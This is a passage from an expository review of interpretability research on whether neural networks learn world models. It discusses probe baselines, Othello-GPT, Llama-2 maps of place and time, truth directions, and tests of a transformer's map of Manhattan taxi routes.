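Another doubt is that the nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from activations that contain little more than the list of moves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Hewitt and Liang (2019) had already measured this problem in research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, they gave probes a second task unrelated to the concept.

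Suppose a probe has to label "the" as a determiner, "dog" as a noun and "runs" as a verb. The control task gives each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence, perhaps "verb" for "the", "determiner" for "dog" and "verb" for "runs". These labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

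Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 grammatical labels.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real labels, but the large nonlinear one can memorise almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on the concept or on something else, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, so it does not show that the concept is missing.

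Li and colleagues also trained the same linear and nonlinear probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, and both reached about 74 per cent accuracy. Random weights still preserve some information about which moves were played, and a square stays occupied once a disc is placed there, so the probes can partly tell which squares are occupied. The nonlinear probe's 98 per cent on the trained network should therefore be compared with 74 per cent. Nanda and colleagues report only 37 per cent for a random network, but always answering "empty" would score higher, so this is probably not a useful baseline.

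Researchers can also retrain the network on shuffled data. Shuffling the moves within each game keeps the same squares but destroys the order that determines the flips, while shuffling moves across all games also changes which squares appear together. They could then run real games through the original and retrained networks and train the same kind of probe on each. If the probe scored 85 per cent on the original network and 80 per cent on the one trained on shuffled games, most of its accuracy would not depend on the network having learned how the game works.

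### Floor, ceiling and headroom

These comparisons do not measure how much of the answer is easy to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, does this with two reference points. The floor is the best score that a set of standard prediction methods can reach from a simple summary of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers the share

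U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The score is R² for quantities and accuracy for categories. A score of 0.6 gives U = 0.5 if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.7, but U = 0 if the floor is also 0.6.

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg tried three increasingly detailed summaries for the floor. The first contains only the move number and the square's position, and gives an accuracy of 0.62. The second adds whether either player used the square in the last four moves and how far it is from the latest move, which raises accuracy to 0.66. The third records who placed a disc on the square and how long ago. It doesn't simulate flips, but a prediction method can learn from it that old discs have often changed colour. Its accuracy is 0.80 for black and white, and 0.81 for "mine" and "theirs".

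Garg then trained new probes on the original Othello-GPT and compared them with the third summary.

| Probe | Labels | Score | Floor | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With the rounded figures, the first row gives (0.745 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.275 and the last gives (0.986 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.93. Garg's values differ slightly because they come from unrounded floors.

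The linear probe for black and white is less accurate than a method that ignores both the network and the flips, so its score alone is not evidence that the network tracks flips. The score is not evidence against this either, because the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" can recover the flips from the same network. A linear method that receives only the third summary scores 0.80 for "mine" and "theirs", so most of the improvement to that probe's 0.986 must come from computation inside Othello-GPT rather than the probe.

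The nonlinear probe's 45 per cent probably understates what the network represents, because Garg trained the probe on only about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than Li and colleagues used. Their score of 98.3 per cent would close roughly 90 per cent of the gap between the same floor and a perfect score, although they used different test positions.

U also depends on the choice of summary. A summary that guessed flips with a few rules of thumb would raise the floor and lower U. The formula doesn't measure whether the network uses what the probe reads, so it complements interventions but can't replace them. Later sections discuss Garg's applications of the formula to language models and to a model of single cells.

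### Local rules and the single board

A network doesn't have to track flips the way a person would, by updating the board one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network with eight layers cannot carry out up to 60 updates in sequence. Some researchers have therefore suggested that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules, each covering a few squares, instead of one compact procedure.

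One neuron in an early layer follows such a rule. If the latest move is A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule ignores the colours of those discs, so it is sometimes wrong and other parts of the network have to correct it.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for these rules by training a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation. Each tree asks a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In a typical rule, a neuron activates when one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine". This pattern makes the empty square a legal move. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7.

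To test whether the rules matter, Singh and colleagues set the neurons for one such pattern to zero. They compared positions where only that pattern made a move legal with positions where only a different pattern did. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell by 0.062 in the first group and by 0.031 in the second. It fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the first group and 0.8 per cent of the second.

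The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the network usually still predicted the move after they were removed. Singh and colleagues conclude that it must have other ways to predict the move. The decision trees may also miss rules that need more than four questions. Other researchers have found components that carry changes of ownership from move to move without following any such rule.

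The local rules are compatible with a single board representation. The rules in layers 5 and 6 take "mine", "theirs" and "empty" as inputs, so something in the network must supply these values, and editing them changes the predicted moves. The rules are, however, evidence against one general procedure for computing the board and the legal moves.

The objection has more support late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, Othello-GPT often has the right legal moves at an earlier layer than it has a fully correct board. By then most squares are full and more of the empty ones are legal, so simpler cues may be enough to find the legal moves. Yet when the researchers edited the model's representation of the board in these positions, errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use the board alongside the simpler cues. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in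 *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models combine mechanisms in this way more generally.

The mixture could matter when someone reuses the network for a new task. In a fine-tuning test (see the section on planetary orbits), Othello networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves.

### Several rule sets in one network

Training on one game doesn't require a network to represent the board separately from that game's rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on pairs of games to find out what each network would share between them. Three of the four pairs included standard Othello. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour, so the middle two discs in a trapped line of four keep theirs. In another, players remove trapped discs from the board and may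 place a disc next to any of their own. A third keeps the standard rules but scrambles the tokens, so that the token for one square stands for another.

Chawla and colleagues trained a linear probe on each game and compared the directions the probes found. The average cosine similarity between standard Othello and the variant that spares the middle discs was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Between standard Othello and the scrambled game it was 0.03, no better than chance. A single rotation of the whole space raised this to 0.98, while the best rotation for random directions reached only 0.68. This suggests that the network represented the two boards in the same arrangement but in different orientations.

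The researchers also edited the network's representation of the board in one game using directions from the other. For the variants with different rules, these edits worked nearly as well as edits with the game's own directions, even for the game with disc removal, where the two sets of directions had a similarity of only 0.67. The network therefore uses largely the same representation of the board under different rules.

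A shared board is a problem when a list of moves is legal in both games but leads to different positions. For the variant that spares the middle discs, Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles this to a few components in layers 4 and 5, which respond mainly to squares where the two positions differ. On ambiguous lists, the network assigned some probability to moves that were legal in only one of the games, and 48 per cent of that probability went to moves legal in standard Othello. Adjusting the components in one direction raised this share to 68 per cent, and adjusting them in the other lowered it to 1 per cent.

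But the network did not always keep track of both boards. A random game with disc removal almost never remains legal in standard Othello beyond about 12 moves. When Chawla and colleagues tested the network on rare longer move lists that were legal in both games, a probe in layer 5 read the standard board with about 99 per cent accuracy but the disc-removal board with only 67 per cent. A probe can therefore be accurate on typical games even if the network represents the board poorly in unusual ones.

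### Illegal moves

Reading the board at each step does not test whether the network has learned how one position leads to the next. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. They found that the total probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but rises to 7.1 per cent by move 58. The error rate of 0.01 per cent that Li and colleagues measured is compatible with this, because they checked only the most probable move.

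Linear probes on the activations could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the three violations from each other. Cao and colleagues then tried to detect violations without training on labelled examples. They measured how far the activations in layer 5 move from one turn to the next, and compared the four steps starting at a given move with the four before it. Unusually short steps after a move suggest that it was illegal. Given one illegal and one legal move chosen at random, this method scores the illegal one higher 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

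The researchers improved this to about 75 per cent with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlap heavily, and no one has tested by intervention whether the network uses the step length.

The results also depend on which games the network is trained on. Li and colleagues also trained a copy of Othello-GPT on about 110,000 human championship games, and their nonlinear probe recovered the board state from it with up to 91 per cent accuracy. But earlier work cited by Cao and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games can treat a move as legal after one opening and illegal after another that leads to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were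 invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

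## Places, dates and truth in language models

Unlike Othello-GPT, a language model learns from text about almost everything, so nobody can list all the states it should represent. Researchers instead pick facts that are easy to look up, such as where a city is or whether a simple statement is true, and test whether probes can predict them from the model's activations.

### Coordinates and dates in Llama-2

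Gurnee and Tegmark (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023) tried to extract a map of the world from language models. They collected the names of places with their latitudes and longitudes, and the names of people, works and news events with their dates. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and recorded the activations at the name's last token. They then trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or dates from these activations, and tested the probes on other names.

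For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. For places within New York City it was only 0.36. Nonlinear probes did little better. Putting a question about the location before the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens there lowered the scores.

A high score does not prove that the network represents positions. If the network only had a yes-or-no feature for each country, a probe could still place every town at the centre of its country by multiplying each feature by that country's average coordinates and adding up the results. The positions on the map would then come from the probe's training labels.

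To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions would score 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a place's country was left out. The probe tended to put missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence for a real map, since the network might have features for larger regions instead. For New York's boroughs, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is not much better than chance.

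### How word counts can contain a map

Li and colleagues say this result needs more work before it can count as a "learned" world model, because word counts may already contain a rough map. For example, suppose we count how often two city names appear in the same passage, scale the counts so that each city scores 100 with itself, and find that the score halves with every 500 kilometres between two cities.

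| | Score with Lisbon | Score with Madrid | Score with Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Madrid | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Barcelona | 25 | 50 | 100 |

The three cities lie roughly on a line, with about 500 kilometres between neighbouring cities. Subtracting the first column from the third gives −75, 0 and 75. Multiplying by 500/75 turns these numbers into distances east of Madrid: −500, 0 and 500 kilometres. The same calculation works for a new city. Zaragoza would score 35 with Lisbon and 71 with Barcelona, which puts it 240 kilometres east of Madrid. It is actually about halfway between Madrid and Barcelona, or about 250 kilometres east.

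*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from such counts. If the rate at which two words occur together depends only on the distance between the places or times they name, the embeddings represent position as a set of waves. The strongest waves vary slowly across the map, so a linear probe can estimate the coordinates from only a few of them. For 48 US states, the patterns calculated from distances alone resembled those in a large language model.

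The months still formed a circle in the right order even when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two month names from the counts. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and they were enough to restore the circle.

The model's input is just a name, not the table of counts, so the model must have stored something during training. To test whether it stored more than these associations, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used ready-made word vectors, which stay the same in every context, on the same places. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.87 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Some cues were unexpected. For example, the names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt".

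Averaged word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors learned for individual Wikipedia articles, which raised R² to 0.79, compared with about 0.90 for Llama-2 on the same places. The median error was 2,448 kilometres, compared with 758 for Llama-2. For years of death, the article vectors did about as well as Llama-2.

Much of Llama-2's advantage comes from identifying the right country. A method that always answers with the average position of the correct country scores 0.96, higher than any of the probes. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35. But when Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country membership could predict and trained a new probe, this correlation rose to 0.55. Llama-2 therefore represents some differences in position within countries, although a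 probe trained on the whole world mostly picks up which country a place is in.

Barenholtz also left entire continents out of the training data, and every probe then did worse than always guessing the average position. This test is harder than leaving out a single country, whose neighbours remain in the training data. The result suggests that the probes can estimate locations that lie among the places they were trained on, but not locations in a new region.

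### Floors from spelling

A place's name can also reveal its location. Garg calculated floors from the two- to four-character strings in each name, without any language model. These strings can include the name of a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The table compares the floors with Gurnee and Tegmark's published scores. Garg could not estimate the ceiling, so the share of headroom recovered is based on an assumed ceiling of 1.

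| Data set | Spelling floor | R², smallest / largest model | Headroom recovered, smallest / largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

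For world and US places, the probes recover 63 to 77 per cent of the headroom, so Llama-2 adds a lot to what can be inferred from spelling. With Barenholtz's article vectors as the floor for world places instead, the probe on the smallest model recovers only about half of the headroom.

The New York scores are not clearly above their floor, which has a 95 per cent interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The largest model's score falls within that interval, and the smallest model's falls below it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, so the probes may be relying only on those cues. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form detailed maps of cities, because the largest model did best here, but it may just use such cues better. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little coherent spatial organisation for Los Angeles in models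 that had no special training for the task.

### Whether models use the map

Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that track place or time. When they set the activation of a neuron that responds to the release dates of creative works to different values, the model's prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared changed. Setting a place neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase about Mount Etna. These tests show that the neurons affect the output, but not that the model relies on the full map that the probe reads.

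In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the spatial representations of two earlier models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. Pushing a city's activations away from its true position made the models worse at naming the city's country. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) objects that the researchers tested only edits based on the real map. It also argues that factual accuracy is the wrong measure of the models' success, because they learned to predict text.

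Later experiments have used positions described in a prompt instead of real geography. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), edits along a probe's directions changed a model's answer about an object's position, for example from left to right. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found less unified representations. Probes for spatial quantities reached an R² of at most about 0.40, their scores fell sharply in the final layers, and different tasks mostly involved different features.

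### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a single direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones on many subjects. They wrote simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They also wrote negated versions of the statements about cities and Spanish words.

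Their main probe uses the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. They recorded the activations at the end of each statement, where in earlier tests swapping activations between a true and a false statement could change whether the model called a statement true or false.

A probe might detect plausible text instead of truth. For ordinary statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability Llama-2 assigned to the text. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" even after "The city of Paris is not in". Negated statements therefore help to distinguish probes that detect truth from probes that detect plausible text.

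Garg calculated floors for these statements from short strings of words and characters. Within a single data set, most floors were near the 50 per cent expected by chance, but they were 97 and 99 per cent for the two sets of number comparisons. A statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is almost always true, so a method can do well by learning which number words tend to appear on each side. High probe accuracy within these two sets is therefore little evidence that a model has a concept of truth.

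Testing a probe on a data set it was not trained on gives stronger evidence, because during training a probe can learn any cue that predicts truth in those particular statements. Number words, for example, do not help to decide whether "carne" means "meat". If a probe that could rely on number words in training still works on translations, it must be using something the two sets share. Garg trained the floor methods on one set and tested them on another, as Marks and Tegmark had done with their probes.

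| Training statements | Test statements | Wording floor | Probe, 13 / 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% / 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50% | 96% / 99% |
| Cities only | Negated cities | 35% | 75% / 37% |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% / 55% |

In the first two rows, the wording is useless for predicting truth, but the probes are almost always right. In the last two rows, the training set is also consistent with a wrong reading. Every cue from "larger than" reverses in "smaller than", so the wording method gets everything wrong. The larger model's probe falls below chance on negated cities, perhaps because it partly detects how closely a city and a country are associated. Including negations in the training set rules out that reading, just as adding 0 + 0 = 0 ruled out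 the wrong digits in the earlier example.

Transfer between data sets can only rule out cues that differ between them. All of these statements are simple and uncontroversial, so Marks and Tegmark cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". They also tested only Llama-2 models.

They then tested whether the models use the direction by adding it to the activations of false statements about translations and measuring how far the model's verdict moved. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. If the edit raises the first average to 0.56, it has covered 1.36 of the 1.6 between them, or 85 per cent. The edit did cover 85 per cent in the 13-billion-weight model, using a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations. The reverse edit, from true to false, covered 97 per cent.

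A direction from text that was merely likely or unlikely still covered 70 per cent and 54 per cent, although the corresponding probe classified truth poorly. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 for these translations, so plausibility may explain part of the effect. The transfer results are harder to explain this way, because the probes also worked on negated translations, where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

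Co-occurrence may also explain how a direction for truth arises. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so recognising whether a text has been true so far helps to predict what follows. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a line. The resulting concept is no less real for coming from co-occurrence, because the network learned it by predicting text in which representing truth is useful.

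### Attributes of the user

Garg also examined probes by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), who tested whether a chatbot represents the person it is talking to. Their probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. When a prompt first asked the model about the user, the probes were 94 to 98 per cent accurate.

The conversations came from language models playing users with known attributes. A method that received only the text set floors of 92 to 98 per cent accuracy, and each of these probe scores fell within the 95 per cent interval of its floor. A second set of probes, which the researchers used to steer the chatbot, scored slightly below the floors. Where the floor is 98 per cent, even a perfect probe could score only two points higher.

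Removing explicit labels from the text may not fix this. Barenholtz used averaged word vectors to identify which of twelve emotions a story described. The stories never named the emotion, yet the method was correct 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random guesses.

When Garg trained the text-only method on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent for the three attributes with suitable data, so part of the original signal was the writing style of the model playing the user. The chatbot may still represent its users, but testing this would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute.

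## Testing a model's map of New York by its routes

Researchers can use probes to read a map from a network's activations, or they can check whether the routes the network produces fit a real map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked routes in Manhattan, where the streets determine which turns are possible at every point of a taxi ride.

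### Training on taxi rides

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each link has one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two links in the same direction. A training sequence consists of an origin, a destination, a list of moves such as "N, N, NW, E", and an end token. The sequences do not include the map or the intersections along the way.

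The origins and destinations came from records of real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes themselves to make three training sets. The first contains the shortest paths. The second contains the shortest paths after the researchers randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contains random walks along legal streets that end at the destination.

They trained a separate transformer on each set to predict the next token. For new pairs of origins and destinations, the transformers produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time.

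### When two histories lead to the same state

To test whether a model tracks the taxi's position, Vafa and colleagues used the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. A history is the list of moves so far, and a continuation is a list of moves that might follow. By this theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both.

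In one example, a player starts at position 1 on a track with three positions and can move left, move right or stay. Moves off the end of the track are invalid.

| Position | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invalid | valid | valid |
| 2 | valid | valid | valid |
| 3 | valid | valid | invalid |

The histories "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so the same continuations are valid after each. For example, "right, left" is valid after both, and "right, right" is invalid after both. The history "right, right" ends at position 3, where another move right is invalid, so it leads to a different state.

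On this track, a single move is enough to tell any two positions apart. On a track with five positions, however, positions 2 and 3 both allow all three moves, so telling them apart takes a longer continuation, such as "left, left", which is valid from position 3 but not from position 2.

A model can nearly always be right about the next step and still lack a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Only full columns are off limits, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without keeping any record of the board. Similarly, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports that Manhattan's intersections have only about 100 different sets of legal moves. A model could predict legal moves by tracking which set applies, even if it confused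 intersections that share a set.

### Compression and distinction

A language model gives every token some probability, so the tests need a cut-off. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1 per cent.

The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The researchers choose an intersection and a destination, and generate two routes of equal length, A and B, that end at the intersection. They sample 30 complete continuations from the model after route A and check whether it also accepts them after route B. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

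The distinction test compares two histories that lead to different states. It considers continuations ending at the first move that is valid after one history but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts only after the history where they are valid. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's predictions that are real.

On the three-position track, we can compare "right", which ends at position 2, with "right, right", which ends at position 3. Among continuations of up to two moves, "right" and "stay, right" are valid only from position 2. If a model accepts "right" only from position 2 but accepts "stay, right" from both positions, its recall is one half. If it also accepts "left, left" only from position 2, where that continuation runs off the track, its precision is also one half.

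| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next move | Position read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Perturbed shortest paths | 31 million | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look excellent when judged by their next move or by a linear probe for the current intersection, but the two trained on shortest paths do badly on both new tests. The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails half of the compression tests. Its compression score is 1.00 when continuations are only one move long, so the disagreements appear only further along the route.

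The compression test is strict. If each continuation has 50 moves, a pair passes only if the model accepts all 1,500 moves after route B. A model that accepted each move with a probability of 99.95 per cent, independently of the others, would pass about 47 per cent of pairs. A score of 0.50 can therefore occur even when disagreements are rare.

The score also depends on the cut-off. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the random-walk model's compression score rose to 0.79, while its distinction recall was still 0.97. At 0.0001 per cent, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11, because the model then also accepted many invalid moves. No cut-off they tried gave perfect scores on both tests, but how far the scores fell short varied a lot.

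A trained network can pass these tests, however. The Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same three measures, in that order.

### The reconstructed map and detours

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of origins and destinations and kept the intersections in their true places. Their algorithm drew the real street for each legal move and added a false street for each illegal one. Each false street led to whichever nearby intersection made as many of the following moves as possible legal.

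Even the map drawn from the random-walk model's routes looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled "northwest" started out towards the east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross the streets between their ends. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers took a set of valid routes and changed one random move in some of them, matching the number of routes the model had got wrong. The map drawn from this set was much closer to the real one.

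The detour test measures whether such errors matter in practice. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's move with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of rides that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
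| Perturbed shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the researchers forced detours using the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability, the random-walk model's result at a 75 per cent detour rate fell to 51 per cent. The training data for the shortest-path models rarely included a taxi off the best route, which may be why even a few detours caused so many failures.

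### A map inside the network

Li and colleagues use the example of a tic-tac-toe lookup table to argue that outputs alone do not show how a model works. On the three-position track, a table of every sequence of up to five moves needs only 363 rows, and it would pass both tests up to that length without storing the player's position. A table of all taxi rides would be too long to store, so a model that passed in Manhattan would have to use something more compact, but the tests would not show what.

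A model can also fail the tests despite having a good map. Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the random-walk model that Vafa's group had tested. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. They then identified the intersection on each new visit by finding the closest average, and for 99.6 per cent of intersections this was correct on at least 90 per cent of visits. A linear probe used the directions to predict the latitude and longitude of intersections it had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.99, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network. Other probes correctly predicted where each legal move would lead 89 per cent of the time, also at intersections they had not been trained on.

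The researchers then edited the taxi's position in the model's activations. Each test used two intersections that were one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one intersection, the researchers subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. The model then chose the right move for the other intersection in 93 per cent of 200 tests. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8 per cent of tests when the researchers used the directions of random intersections instead.

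Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to the model losing track of where the taxi is on this map. The directions for about 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model may choose a move that is legal only at that other intersection. Many mix-ups between intersections are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions.

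The signal is weakest late in a ride when the destination is still far away. In the routes used for the reconstructed map, the median distance from origin to destination was 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues generated similar rides, only 5.4 per cent of positions were at least 60 moves into the ride and 20 moves from the destination, but 57 per cent of the illegal moves occurred there.

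This may also explain why randomly altered routes gave a better map than the model's own routes did. An altered route continues from the right intersection after its one wrong move. A model that has lost track of the taxi's position may continue as if the taxi were several blocks away, and the algorithm then has to draw a long false street.

The compression test has a similar weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the activations at the end of both routes indicated the correct intersection every time, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score fell from 0.98 when the destination was up to 4 moves away to 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away, so the test partly measures how hard the rest of the ride is.

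As a further check, they added the direction representing the correct intersection to the activations after every move. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on the harder detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. About two thirds of the shortfall in compression remained, so either this method restores the position imperfectly or the model has other problems.

For the other two models, the poor test scores do reflect a poor internal map. The same method reliably identified only 13 per cent of the intersections in the model trained on shortest paths, and 17 per cent in the one trained on perturbed paths. Probes for where a move leads were right 24 per cent of the time for the first model and 12 per cent for the second.

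### Training choices that improve the map

The choice of routes made the largest difference. The random-walk set is also the largest, but size alone probably doesn't explain its advantage, because the perturbed set has ten times as many routes as the set of shortest paths and produced no better map.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) changed the training task as well. Besides predicting the next token, their network learns to predict its own next activations from the current ones and the next token. This encourages it to keep everything it needs for later predictions in a single compact state. They trained a narrower network on the same random walks, going through the data six times instead of once.

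The map reconstructed from this network's routes had only a few false streets, most of them short. But Teoh and colleagues tested routes of up to 50 moves instead of 100, so that failures of long-range planning would not count against the map. Beckmann and colleagues later ran the original tests on the same networks.

| Model trained on random walks | Compression, shorter routes | Random detours, shorter routes | Compression, original test | Least likely moves as detours, original test |
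|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large model | – | – | 0.52 | 63.1% |
| Narrower model, standard training | 0.65 | 85% | 0.52 | 77.5% |
| Narrower model, next-latent prediction | 0.71 | 95% | 0.56 | 78.5% |

Longer training and the new task therefore made the models cope better with detours, but compression on the original test barely improved.

Changing the training task helped even less when the training routes were shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict eight tokens ahead and to match the activations it would have at those later steps. Compression rose from 0.11 to 0.14, and the share of valid rides with 1 per cent detours rose from 69 to 73 per cent, but distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

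### Worlds without a list of states

The compression and distinction tests require a reference with a finite number of states and known rules. In the taxi experiment, a state is a pair of current and destination intersections, which gives about 21 million states. Most of what people write about has no such reference, so Vafa and colleagues could test general language models only on a small artificial world, a puzzle about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined where everyone sat. But its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often treated the same new clue differently depending on which set came before. The group later developed a test based on learning new tasks (see the section on planetary orbits).

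In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) search for counterexamples, which avoids both the probability cut-off and the need for a finite number of states. They trained 24 networks on chess games and played them against a program that picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. A network trained on 10 million random games eventually made an illegal move in 97 per cent of games against this program, compared with 67 per cent against an opponent that made random legal moves.

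None of the 24 networks always played legally. Always playing legally is a weaker standard than Vafa and colleagues' standard, because a network could meet it without ever predicting some legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity chose it because samples alone cannot guarantee that a model learns to accept all valid sequences and no others, even in a world with finitely many states.

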